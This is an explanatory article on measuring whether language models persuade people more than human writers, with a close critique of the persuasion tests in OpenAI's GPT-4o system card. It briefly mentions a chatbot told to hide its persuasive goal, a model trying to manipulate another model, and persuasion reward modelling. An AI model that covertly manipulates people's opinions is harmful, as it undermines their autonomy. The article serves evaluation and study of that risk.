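# Measuring the persuasiveness of language models against human-written articles, and what win rates in small test sets can support

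## How does an experiment measure whether a text changes opinions?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write text by training on an enormous amount of existing writing. The chatbots ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Since the early 2020s, political scientists and AI companies have measured how persuasive these models are by giving people a text to read, asking for their opinions, and comparing the effects of model-written and human-written texts on those opinions.

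Developers run these tests partly because a persuasive model could help people spread disinformation or talk others into acting against their own interests. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, gave this reason in *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (April 2024). At OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, the result could also affect whether a model was released. The *GPT-4o System Card*, OpenAI's 2024 safety report on that model, lists persuasion among four categories of danger, and OpenAI's rules barred it from deploying a model graded above the "high" threshold until safeguards had lowered the grade.

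To measure whether a text changes opinions, researchers have to give it to people. Suppose a professional writer and a language model have each written an article of about the same length in favour of a proposed tax on sugary drinks, and we want to know whether the model's article is as persuasive as the professional's. Close reading can't settle this, because an article that a critic admires may not change ordinary readers' opinions. Nor can asking another model to score the articles, since Anthropic tried this and found that the models' scores did not correlate well with human judgements.

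### The standard experiment

The researcher first chooses a stance that people can agree or disagree with, such as "The government should tax sugary drinks." The model's article and the professional's article both argue for it. A computer randomly assigns each recruit to read one of the two articles or nothing on the subject. Everyone then rates their agreement with the stance, say from 0 (not at all) to 100 (completely), and the researcher compares the groups' average ratings.

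Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, used this design with 25,982 American adults recruited online. Each person gave an opinion on one of ten policy stances. Some first read a message of roughly 150 to 250 words written by human researchers, others first read a message from one of 24 language models, and the rest read nothing.

Researchers assign articles at random because people who choose their own reading already differ before they start. Supporters of the tax might pick the article with the friendlier headline, and the researcher would then mistake their existing opinions for the article's effect. Random assignment spreads supporters, opponents and indifferent people about evenly across the groups, so any later difference between the group averages comes from either the text or chance. This protection weakens if readers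 of one article quit partway through more often than readers of the other, because the people who remain in the two groups may no longer be alike.

The people who read nothing form the control group, and their average opinion is the baseline. The *persuasive effect* of a text is the average opinion of its readers minus the control group's average. If the control group averages 50, readers of the professional's article average 56, and readers of the model's article average 55, then the human article has an effect of 6 points and the model's article has an effect of 5. The model's effect minus the human article's is −1 point, and the ratio of the two is 5/6, or 83%.

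A control group shows whether the two articles moved people by five or six points or not at all. The difference between the articles can be calculated without one, since 55 − 56 is −1 whatever the people who read nothing think, but the ratio of their effects cannot. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared six articles from covert propaganda campaigns, which originated in Iran or Russia, with articles on the same topics by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Of the people who had read no article on a topic, 24.4% agreed with its main claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. Dividing 43.5 by 47.4 would make GPT-3 seem 92% as persuasive. Subtracting the control figure first gives effects of 23.0 points for the original propaganda and 19.1 for GPT-3, a ratio of 83%.

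Those figures are shares of people who agreed. Goldstein and colleagues also scored the answers on a five-step scale from 0 to 100 and averaged the scores. Points on the two measures are not equivalent. For example, a reader who moves from "disagree" to "neither agree nor disagree" adds 25 points to their own score but nothing to the share of people who agree. Effects from different experiments are comparable only if the experiments measured opinion in the same way.

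Control groups also vary between studies. Goldstein and colleagues used the same people as both control and treatment groups. Each respondent gave an opinion on four topics without reading about them, then read articles on the other two. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested live text chats instead of articles. Its control group chatted with ChatGPT about something neutral and non-political, so that the effect of simply having a conversation would not be counted as persuasion. Anthropic showed people arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and found that opinions barely moved. This is some evidence against careless answering but a weak check on anything else, because people who are certain where water freezes have no reason to change their answer, whereas people with a vague view on content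 moderation may answer slightly differently the second time even without reading an argument.

### Asking once or asking twice

In the sugar-tax experiment, people give their opinion once, after reading. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) describes this design as still the default in political science. The alternative is to also ask people before they read. In Anthropic's test, a person rated a claim from 1 (completely oppose) to 7 (completely support), read an argument of about 250 words for it, and rated it again. Anthropic measured persuasion as the second rating minus the first.

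Asking for readers' opinions before they read the text, as well as after, makes the measurement more precise. People's opinions on a sugar tax differ far more than any article is likely to change them. If one reader starts at 10 and another at 90, a shift of 5 points is hard to see against that spread. The first answer lets the researcher compare each reader's later opinion with their own starting point. If r is the correlation between first and second answers (0 if the first is no guide to the second, 1 if it predicts the second perfectly), then adjusting for the first answer multiplies the spread by √(1 − r²). At r = 0.8 the factor is 0.6, which improves precision as much as recruiting nearly three times as many readers.

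People who have just given a number may stick to it when asked again. Anthropic listed this anchoring effect among the limitations of its own test, in which most participants either kept their rating or raised it by one step. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) found across six studies that asking twice tended to give the same results as asking once. However, *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) repeated the comparison with 13,163 people and found that asking twice shrank the measured effects by about 20% on average (the plausible range was 11.5% to 28.5%), but cut the typical chance error by a median of 49.4%.

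That second figure is slightly too favorable for present purposes, because in half of their comparisons each person answered two versions of a question. In the nine where each person saw only one message, as in most tests of persuasive articles, the cut ranged from 31% to 48%. The direction of the bias is also uncertain for policy texts. McDonald and Hanmer (2023), in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, ran two experiments on material much closer to a persuasion test and found the opposite tendency. Respondents who had the chance to revise their answer did so, and the effects were larger.

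Asking participants for their opinion both before and after reading still seems better for comparing a model with a human, because it reduces the noise by a third or more. If anchoring reduces both effects by a fifth, 6 and 5 become 4.8 and 4, so the difference shrinks by only a fifth, from −1 to −0.8, and the ratio stays at 83%.

Some researchers go further and give each person both treatments in turn. This requires even fewer readers, but the first text may affect the response to the second, which is called carryover. Liu and Zhang calculate that if the average carryover differs between the two reading orders, the combined estimate is off by half that difference. In the sugar-tax example, suppose that reading the human article first adds 2 points more to the later rating than reading the model's article first. The true difference of −1 would then be estimated as 0.

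### How much of the result is luck?

If the sugar-tax experiment were repeated with new readers, the averages would not be exactly 50, 56 and 55 again. The *standard error* is the typical size of this chance error in an estimate. It is easily confused with the standard deviation (SD), which describes how widely individual answers vary around their average. *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews*, a tutorial, lists this confusion among the most common mistakes in entering data. Recruiting more readers lowers the standard error, because high and low answers cancel more completely in a larger group. The SD stays roughly the same, because adding readers does not make people agree more.

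For one group of n readers, the standard error of the average is SD/√n. A comparison of two groups contains the luck of both. The squares of independent errors add, which gives SD²/n + SD²/n = 2 × SD²/n, and the square root of that is the standard error of the difference:

s = SD × √(2/n)

Here n is the number of readers in each group, and the formula assumes that the groups have the same size and the same SD. An SD of 30 points is realistic, since the experiments by Jordan and colleagues that asked readers only once had SDs between 25 and 41 points on a scale of this length. With an SD of 30 and 500 readers in each group, s = 30 × √(2/500), or about 1.9 points.

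A *95% confidence interval* runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. If researchers computed one in every experiment, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true value. In the example, the interval extends 3.7 points on either side of the estimate.

| Comparison | Estimate (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human article minus control | 6 | 2.3 to 9.7 |
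| Model article minus control | 5 | 1.3 to 8.7 |
| Model article minus human article | −1 | −4.7 to 2.7 |

The first two intervals lie entirely above zero, so those results are *statistically significant*, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them if the text had no effect. The p-value is the probability that chance would produce a difference at least this large if there were no true difference, and the usual cut-off for significance is 5%. For the last row, p is about 0.60. So both articles persuade, but the experiment doesn't establish which is more persuasive, or that they are equally persuasive. The model's article might be almost 5 points worse or nearly 3 points better. The ratio of 83% is even less certain, with an interval of about 28% to 180% by the standard method for ratios.

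After Hackenburg and colleagues coached elite debaters for their 2026 chat experiments, the debaters' persuasive effect was 1.0 point higher than before, with an interval from −0.5 to +2.5 and p = 0.20. The coaching may have done nothing, or it may have helped by a couple of points. Rankings can also mislead when estimates are uncertain. In its results on immigration, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 first with an effect of 0.193 and a standard error of 0.121, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5 with 0.158 and 0.067. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives −0.04 to 0.43 for Claude and 0.03 to 0.29 for GPT-5, so only GPT-5's effect is clearly distinguishable from zero.

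Two averages on a chart can differ significantly even if their error bars overlap. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* reports that a large majority of the scientists in several informal polls assumed otherwise. With 500 readers in each group, the 95% error bar on a group's average extends 2.6 points either way, so the bars of two averages overlap if the averages are less than 5.2 points apart. But the margin of error on the difference between them is only 3.7 points, so a difference of 4.5 points is significant even though the bars overlap.

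### Cases, wins and win rates

One pair of articles on one policy gives little evidence about a model's persuasiveness, so researchers test several topics. A *case* is one unit on which they compare model and human, usually a political topic with its texts. (OpenAI calls this an "instance".) Each case has its own difference between the model text's effect and the human text's effect, with its own standard error s. The *aggregate difference* is the average of these differences over all cases.

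A *win* is a case where the model's measured effect is larger than that of the human text, and the *win rate* is the share of cases that are wins. Suppose a test covers four policies and the differences (model minus human) are −3, +2, −1 and −2 points. The aggregate difference is −1 point and the win rate is one in four, or 25%. The win rate would be the same if the second difference were +0.2 or +12. OpenAI found that GPT-4o exceeded human-written text "in three instances out of twelve", which is also a win rate of 25%.

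A win requires only that the model's measured effect be larger than the human one, which can happen by chance. If the model's sugar-tax article were truly 1 point less persuasive than the professional's, and s were 1.9, the model would still win in about three of every ten repetitions of the experiment. A *significant win* must also pass a statistical test, usually at the 5% level. With s at 1.9, the model's measured effect would have to exceed the human one by about 3.7 points.

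## What did OpenAI test and report for GPT-4o?

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and published its system card on 8 August. The model can reply in speech or writing, so OpenAI ran separate persuasion tests for text and voice. It graded the voice results as low risk and wrote that the text results "marginally" crossed from low into medium.

### The text test

OpenAI had GPT-4o write articles and chat with people about political topics. It then compared how these articles and chats affected people's opinions with how articles by professional human writers did. GPT-4o's articles and chats were not more persuasive than the human-written content overall, but they "exceeded the human interventions in three instances out of twelve".

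OpenAI could truthfully write "not more persuasive in aggregate" about a model that was 5 points behind the professionals, level with them, or ahead by an amount that chance could explain. The phrase would also fit the sugar-tax example, where the difference was −1 point with an interval from −4.7 to 2.7. OpenAI's description of the text test gives no aggregate difference or standard error, so readers can't tell which of these happened.

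OpenAI also doesn't explain what the twelve instances are. Its chart of the results names only three topics, which are abortion, the minimum wage and immigration. For each topic, and for the aggregate, the chart has three bars for liberals and three for conservatives. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, an article on how AI companies report safety tests, identifies the three bars as human articles, AI articles and AI chatbots. The twelve instances may be comparisons of each AI bar with the human bar beside it, which would give 3 topics × 2 political leanings × 2 AI formats = 12.

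If this guess is right, six of the comparisons involve GPT-4o's articles and six involve its chatbot. The three wins might all belong to the articles, or all to the chatbot, so the total doesn't show how often GPT-4o's articles beat the professionals' articles. The comparisons also wouldn't be statistically independent, because some would share a baseline. For example, liberals who read the human article on abortion would be the baseline for both the AI article and the chatbot, and an unusually low average in that one group could give the model two wins.

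"Exceeded" is ambiguous too, since it could mean that GPT-4o was ahead by any margin or only by a statistically significant one. Under the first reading, the model was level or behind in the other nine instances. Under the second, it may have been ahead in several of those nine, but not significantly. OpenAI also doesn't report how often the human articles were significantly ahead of the model, which would help in judging the result under either reading.

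Comparing a chatbot with a human-written article is also a problem because the chatbot's words come from a model and the reader can argue back. Suppose a chatbot moves people by 8 points on the minimum wage and a professional's article moves them by 6. The extra 2 points might come from GPT-4o's skill, but they might equally come from the conversation, since people may be easier to convince when they can raise objections and get replies, whoever is replying. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would have needed human writers to chat with participants too.

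### The voice test

In the voice test, OpenAI compared GPT-4o with people, using both audio clips and spoken conversations. The more than 3,800 participants lived in US states where three election forecasters all rated the Senate race as safe for one party, presumably so that the experiment could not influence a close election.

OpenAI also changed what it measured. Instead of opinions on political topics, it measured "hypothetical party preferences", and it surveyed people again a week later. The voice and text results are therefore not on the same scale. OpenAI's chart gives these effects for the voice test:

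| | GPT-4o | Human | GPT-4o minus human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio clip, straight afterwards | 6.08% | 7.82% | −1.74 |
| Conversation, straight afterwards | 5.74% | 8.85% | −3.11 |
| Audio clip, one week later | −0.72% | 1.19% | −1.91 |
| Conversation, one week later | 0.82% | 1.78% | −0.96 |

GPT-4o's clips had 78% of the effect of the human clips, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of the human conversations. OpenAI concluded that the voice model "was not more persuasive than a human" in either format.

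The test may have been too small to establish that GPT-4o was clearly worse, even though the two ratios suggest it was. OpenAI's text gives no standard errors, but a rough estimate is possible. If the percentages are shares of people who prefer a party, about half of the participants prefer it, and OpenAI divided 3,800 people equally among a control group and the four kinds of audio, then each group has 760 people. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer that splits evenly is 50 points, so the standard error of the difference between two groups is 50 × √(2/760), or about 2.6 points. The margin of error is therefore about 5 points, larger than either of the immediate gaps.

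If OpenAI also asked people for their preference beforehand, and the two answers had a correlation of 0.8, the margin would shrink to about 3 points. The gap of 3.11 between the conversations would then be just large enough to be significant, but the gap of 1.74 between the clips still would not. These are guesses about the design, but they are a reason for caution about the 78% in particular.

In the follow-up survey a week later, all four effects lay between −0.72% and 1.78%. On either version of the calculation above, chance could produce any of these figures without a lasting effect. The negative figure for GPT-4o's clips is therefore weak evidence that they backfired, and the human recordings and conversations show no clear lasting effect either. The debriefing, in which OpenAI played participants clips supporting the opposite side, can't explain the decline because it took place after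 they had completed the follow-up survey.

### The risk levels

The grades "low" and "medium" come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a set of rules for tracking dangerous abilities in its models. The framework defines persuasive ability by the kind of human persuasion that a model could make cheap. Strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human work, such as a personal conversation or a polished podcast, whereas a model could produce content up to its own level of ability at almost no cost. The framework has four levels:

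| Level | What the model's content can do | OpenAI's reason for the level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Persuade about as well as a low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little impact |
| Medium | Persuade about as well as typical human content, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source or a one-to-one conversation with a randomly chosen person | The effect could resemble hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce for politics, marketing or scams |
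| High | Persuade about as well as a "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | It could help someone control countries or extract secrets |

These definitions alone are too loose to grade an experiment. They don't specify how many points a text must move its readers, or how close it must come to an op-ed to count as comparable. OpenAI called its levels "speculative" and left the details of the tests to a scorecard.

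The framework includes a mock scorecard in which an imaginary model rates medium for persuasion before OpenAI applies any safeguards. In one entry, a "political articles eval", the model's content increases belief in a political issue "significantly compared to human-generated controls (X% vs Y%)". The controls are human-made content, not people who read nothing. X and Y are placeholders, and OpenAI warns that all the specifics are purely illustrative.

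The mock entry also sets a different standard from the definition of medium. A model that only equalled a reputable op-ed would fit the definition, but it would not have the significant advantage over human content that the mock entry describes. A second mock entry compares long-term conversations with a digital "friend" that is either a model or a real person. GPT-4o's text test did not compare its chatbot with a person holding the same kind of conversation.

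For the real test, OpenAI reports that it used "pre-registered thresholds". Pre-registering a threshold means writing it down before seeing the data, so that nobody can change it to suit the result. This is good practice, but researchers usually publish the registered plan so that others can check it. OpenAI's card omits the thresholds, so readers can't tell whether the medium rating was based on the three wins, the aggregate result or something else.

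OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee drawn from across the company, reviewed the results and recommended a rating of "borderline medium" for persuasion before safeguards, and low for cybersecurity, for biological and similar threats, and for the model's ability to act autonomously. Under the framework, a model's overall rating was its highest rating in any category. GPT-4o's overall rating of medium therefore came only from the text persuasion test, since voice persuasion was also rated low.

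The difference between low and medium did not affect the release, because OpenAI's rules held back only models rated above medium. OpenAI has since changed its approach. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would handle such risks through its terms of service and by monitoring how people use its models.

### What OpenAI left out

Apart from the thresholds and the meanings of "exceeded" and "instances", the card omits several details that a reader would need in order to judge the text test:

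- The number of participants. In the sugar-tax example, 500 readers for each article gave a standard error of about 1.9 points. If those readers divide evenly into liberals and conservatives, each half has 250 people and the standard error rises to about 2.7. The figure of 3,800 belongs to the voice test, and OpenAI gives no equivalent for text.
- The claims that the articles defended. "Immigration" could mean an article for or against admitting more people. It isn't clear whether liberals and conservatives read the same articles, or articles that challenged their own side.
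- The opinion questions. OpenAI doesn't give their wording or the scale, or explain whether it asked people before reading, after reading or both.
- The human writers. "Professional" could describe a newspaper columnist, a campaign speechwriter or a freelancer whom OpenAI paid by the article. Nor does OpenAI state how many human articles it used on each topic.
- The instructions to GPT-4o. OpenAI writes that its tests for dangerous abilities included custom training "where relevant", but not whether persuasion was one of the relevant areas. If it gave the model only a simple instruction, someone who tried harder might get more persuasive articles out of it.

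The most damaging omission is probably the number of participants. Without it, readers can't estimate how easily chance could have produced GPT-4o's three wins, even if they know which instances it won.

### How the press and commentators read the result

Most reports included both parts of OpenAI's finding. News Arena India reported that the AI content was not generally more persuasive but was more effective in three out of twelve instances. The Siasat Daily's *Latest AI model poses ‘medium risk’ for political persuasion via text* put the risk rating in the headline and quoted OpenAI's full sentence below it.

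Other accounts turn an "instance" into a piece of writing. beSpacific's *OpenAI says its latest GPT-4o model is 'medium' risk* quotes a report by The Verge, a technology news site, which described "some writing samples" from GPT-4o as better at swaying readers than human text, though not overall. Crowley (2024), in a newsletter about AI, wrote that GPT-4o had generated more persuasive text "in 3 out of 12 cases". If the twelve instances include chatbot conversations, some or all of the three successes may have been conversations rather than pieces of writing.

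The reports also differ on who did the testing. Crowley credited external red-teamers, people recruited to look for weaknesses in a company's models. But according to the report that beSpacific quotes, an OpenAI spokesperson said that an internal team had created the preparedness evaluations, which include the persuasion tests. OpenAI did recruit more than 100 external red-teamers for GPT-4o. The model's card describes their work separately and doesn't credit them with the persuasion study, so Crowley's version makes the result sound more independent than it was.

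Some readers of the card could have missed the model's wins. Willison (2024), a blog post published on the same day as the card, reports only the voice results on GPT-4o's persuasiveness, including the 78% and 65%. It omits the text test, even though that test produced the medium rating.

Samadi argues that the three wins support a narrow claim about particular conditions and topics, but give much less support to the broad claim that GPT-4o is more persuasive than human writers, which the aggregate result contradicts. Samadi also expects people to keep repeating the label "medium" for longer than the word "marginally", and headlines from August 2024 support this prediction. *Latest AI model poses 'medium risk'* omits "marginally", as does the headline that beSpacific reproduced.

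Samadi is more generous about the card's openness and considers the section relatively strong, because a reader can reconstruct the steps from the experiment to the public rating. That seems too generous. A reader can see that OpenAI compared GPT-4o with human writers and then rated the model medium, but OpenAI didn't publish the threshold that connects the comparison to the rating.

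## What makes a comparison with human writing fair?

The researchers' choice of writers, drafts and topic can determine whether the model or the humans are rated more persuasive. OpenAI's GPT-4o system card leaves most of these choices unexplained, so it helps to work out which side each one favours.

### The human writer

Whether a model beats humans can depend on which human score it is compared with. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), the safety report on a later model, gives an example from outside persuasion. In a multiple-choice test of laboratory know-how, every model scored above the median expert (57%), but none scored above the experts' consensus (80%).

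The choice of human persuaders can also change the result. In their 2026 chat experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that randomly recruited members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters by 8.3. A model with an effect of 6 points would beat the first group and lose to the other two. The comparison therefore favours the model when the baseline is crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, and the humans when it is champions.

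These groups differed in more than skill. The random recruits earned £12 an hour, with a £10 bonus for the best tenth. The debaters earned £30 an hour, did about eight hours of paid research, chose the issues, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some of the 3.6-point gap between them may therefore come from effort and preparation. Anthropic also offered its human writers a bonus for the most persuasive argument. A flat fee favours the model because it gives writers less reason to revise.

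Professional writers don't necessarily specialize in persuasion. A journalist may be very good at explaining a tax but have little practice at changing anyone's mind about it, whereas a campaign speechwriter persuades people for a living. The right baseline depends on the question. OpenAI's definition of medium risk mentions a typical op-ed from a reputable news source, so an average over many such op-eds would be a suitable baseline for it. To show that a model is more persuasive than the best humans, researchers would have to find those people and compare the model with them.

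Whoever the writers are, one article is too few to show how persuasive professionals' writing on a topic is in general. Suppose that the true effects of professionals' articles on the sugar tax have a mean of 6 points and a standard deviation of 2 points, and that the same is true of the model's articles. The two sides are then equally good, but if the researchers pick one article from each, the typical gap between the two articles is 2 × √2, or about 2.8 points, in either direction. With more readers, the researchers could measure this gap more precisely, but it would be no more representative of the two sides.

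*Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, a review of research on different ways of writing a message, gives some reason to expect this problem. It reports that the differences in persuasiveness between versions are rather small and vary a lot across comparisons.

### The model's output

Researchers also have to decide which of the model's texts to use. They can take the first one, average over several prompts, or generate many and keep the best. Anthropic used four prompts, reasoning that different models may be more persuasive under different instructions. Researchers have not agreed on a best prompt. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) contrast their results with earlier findings that telling a model to provide information makes it more persuasive. A single weak prompt favours the human writers, and so does an average that includes weak prompts, if the question is how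 persuasive a text a determined user could get from the model.

Selection can favour either side. The table continues the example in which both sides' texts average 6 points with a standard deviation of 2. It assumes that the effects follow a bell curve and that the researchers can identify the best text without error.

| What readers see | Model's effect | Human effect | Model minus human |
|---|---|---|---|
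| A typical text from each side | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| The model's best of five, a typical human article | 8.3 | 6.0 | +2.3 |
| A typical model text, the humans' best of five | 6.0 | 8.3 | −2.3 |
| The best of five from each side | 8.3 | 8.3 | 0 |

In practice the researchers would have to find the best text by testing all five. With 500 readers per text, they would sometimes pick the wrong one by chance, and the average gain would fall from 2.3 points to about 1.9. The winning text would also score about 0.9 points too high on average in this first round, so the final comparison needs new readers.

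Human texts have often been selected too. A newspaper editor chooses an op-ed over other submissions, so comparing it with a model's first draft favours the human. A fair comparison uses either typical texts from both sources or the best texts from both.

People using these models might realistically generate several drafts and select the most persuasive, because extra drafts cost almost nothing. *Can we predict persuasiveness better than Anthropic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this kind of selection is a crucial part of automated persuasion. The post treats Anthropic's failure to get useful persuasiveness scores from its models as good news, at least on its face, but more recent evidence is less reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, used persuasion reward modelling, in which a second model is trained to score how persuasive a reply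 is likely to be. This made a small open-source model at least as persuasive as much larger ones.

### The text

Length is the easiest property to check. A longer article has room for more arguments, although readers may skim it or give up. In the chat experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and the debaters' averaged 54. When the researchers limited the AI to about 51 words and made it wait about as long as a human would take to type, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. They changed length and speed together, so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from the word limit. The effect may also be different for articles than for chats.

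Comparing articles of equal length is fair for testing whether a model uses 250 words better than a professional does. But if the question is what a campaign could do with the model, a word limit hides a real advantage, because the model can write more with no extra work from its user.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead largely to the amount of information it could supply, so facts are worth counting separately from words. But a few more facts may have little effect. After coaching, the debaters made about 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, but were not significantly more persuasive.

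If only one side's text is fact-checked, invented facts favour the other. The unchecked side will usually be the model, since a newspaper may have removed a false statistic from the professional's article before publishing it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) corrected factual errors in their model's messages by hand and made no other edits. This approach is reasonable if the researchers also report how much they corrected. Otherwise readers can't tell how much of the model's persuasiveness would remain after editing.

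The model also has an advantage if the human article had a different purpose. Researchers tell the model to change readers' views on the exact issue that the survey will ask about. An op-ed writer may have wanted to rally supporters, embarrass a minister or amuse subscribers. Chen and colleagues used standard campaign advertisements as their baseline. These are closer in purpose than news articles, though some are meant to raise money or increase turnout rather than change minds.

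The date of writing can favour either side. The wages and prices in a 2019 article about the minimum wage will look out of date to someone reading it in 2024. But a model's article may omit a court ruling issued after its training data was collected, while a columnist writing the week of the ruling would mention it. Researchers can avoid both problems by commissioning new human articles and giving the writers and the model the same instructions and access to the same sources.

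### The topic

Most American adults have heard the arguments on OpenAI's topics, such as abortion, many times. Gallegos and colleagues chose policies that people rarely discuss, such as paying college athletes and researching geoengineering, because weak opinions are easier to change, which makes differences between texts easier to detect.

Comparisons on partisan issues where readers have already made up their minds are more likely to find "no difference", which makes the less persuasive source look as good as the other. Suppose texts from one source, human or model, always have 20% more effect than texts from the other. On an unfamiliar policy, the effects might be 12 and 10 points, a gap of 2. On abortion, they might be 2.4 and 2, a gap of 0.4. Because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of readers, an experiment would need 25 times as many readers to detect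 the smaller gap equally well.

The gap between human and machine can also depend on the issue and the audience. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's lead over humans ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across the ten issues. It was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* sorted debate topics by whether people's opinions on them were weak, medium or strong, which makes such differences visible. Letting one side choose the topics favours that side, and in the chat experiments the debaters chose them.

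### What readers know about the author

Naming the AI as the author should favour the human text if readers distrust machines. Gallegos and colleagues tested this by giving 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written about one of four policies. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some that a human policy expert did, and the rest saw no label. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. The rise was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label, but the interval ran from 2.89 points smaller to 0.80 points larger. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label.

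This is less reassuring than the paper's title suggests. A penalty of nearly 3 points is still possible, and the model and the professional differed by only 1 point in the sugar-tax example. When the researchers left out people who didn't believe the label they saw, the estimated penalty rose to 1.82 points and only just missed statistical significance. Labeling both texts or neither is safest.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, ran a similar test on live chats with 1,500 British adults. A prominent AI label made no meaningful difference, and they could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. But at least 98% of participants in every group, including those who saw no label, knew they had talked to an AI, so the label gave them no new information. Articles are different, since 39% of people who saw no label in the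 experiment by Gallegos and colleagues thought a human had written the message and 31% thought an AI had.

Telling people about the *intention* behind a text can have a much larger effect. A third group in the British experiment saw the chatbot's instructions, including the stance it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. Their opinions moved by 6.3 points, compared with about 13 in the other groups. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned some participants before a chat that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warnings cut opinion change by 48% (interval 37% to 60%). The second experiment alone provided weaker evidence (p = 0.053 for the general warning).

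Both experiments tested chats, and the effect on articles may be smaller. Still, researchers could easily create this imbalance by accident. If they tell participants in a consent form that an AI will try to change their minds, but present the human text as an ordinary newspaper column, that notice alone might halve the model's measured effect.

### Rated persuasiveness and opinion change

Some studies ask people how persuasive they find a text instead of asking what they think about the policy. These ratings can differ from the text's effect on people's opinions. A committed opponent of the sugar tax might give an article five out of five for persuasiveness and remain just as opposed, while someone who finds the article clumsy might change their mind because of one figure in it.

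Research on authorship labels suggests that the choice of measure could change the result. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged identical arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labelled as written by an AI instead of a human. Gallegos and colleagues measured support for the policy instead, and found that the AI label did not significantly reduce it. If labels affect ratings more than they affect opinions, a study that asks people to rate labelled texts will favour the human-written ones.

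Health researchers have argued about ratings for years, because they use them to choose between advertisements before a campaign. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, which pooled 40 results, found a correlation of 0.41 between rated effectiveness and people's attitudes, after correcting for measurement error. Critics reply that a correlation between *people* doesn't show that ratings put *messages* in the right order. A small invented example shows why:

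| | Ratings by three readers (1 to 5) | Their opinion change (points) | Average rating | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article A | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 5, 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Article B | 3, 4, 5 | 2, 4, 6 | 4 | 4 |

Across the six readers, higher ratings go with larger changes of opinion (correlation 0.66). Article A is more persuasive than article B, even though B has higher ratings.

Ratings can be tested directly by checking how often the better-rated message of a pair is also the more effective one. In a 2018 review of 151 pairs, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe found that this happened 58% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. However, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, which itself relies on ratings, cites newer randomised research in which vaping-prevention advertisements with higher ratings also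 did more to reduce people's susceptibility to vaping. Ratings may well carry some information about persuasion, but they are a poor substitute for measuring opinions when the texts are close in quality.

### The ChangeMyView test

After GPT-4o's release, OpenAI reported a test that relies on ratings. It uses r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their minds award a "delta" to the reply that persuaded them.

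OpenAI collected posts from the forum and persuasive replies by its users, then prompted its models to reply to the same posts. Human evaluators read a post with a human or AI reply and rated the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. From 3,000 such evaluations, OpenAI calculated the probability that a randomly chosen model reply was rated higher than a randomly chosen human reply, which it called the model's percentile.

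In December 2024 OpenAI put GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1-mini and o1 at roughly the 80th to 90th percentile, and said it would regard a score above the 95th as clearly superhuman. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, from early 2025, gives the same range for o3-mini. An Ars Technica report, reposted on a forum as *OpenAI: Our models are more persuasive than 82% of Reddit users*, adds that the model behind ChatGPT in 2022 had reached only the 38th percentile. OpenAI (2025) left the test out of its GPT-4.5 system card in February 2025 and reported two games in which the model tried to manipulate another model. It also said it was reconsidering how to assess persuasion, because real influence campaigns depend on things like personalisation and repeated exposure as well as persuasive writing.

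The Ars Technica headline describes the result as a comparison with people. OpenAI compared its models with a set of replies it had picked because they were persuasive, and did not measure each user's ability.

An 80th percentile on this test is also very different from winning 80% of cases against professional articles. The human baseline is forum replies by people who were not hired to write. The score comes from ratings by outside evaluators, and OpenAI did not ask whether the evaluators or the original posters had changed their minds. This explains how a version of GPT-4o could score so high here even though OpenAI had found the model's articles and chats no more persuasive overall than professional writing.

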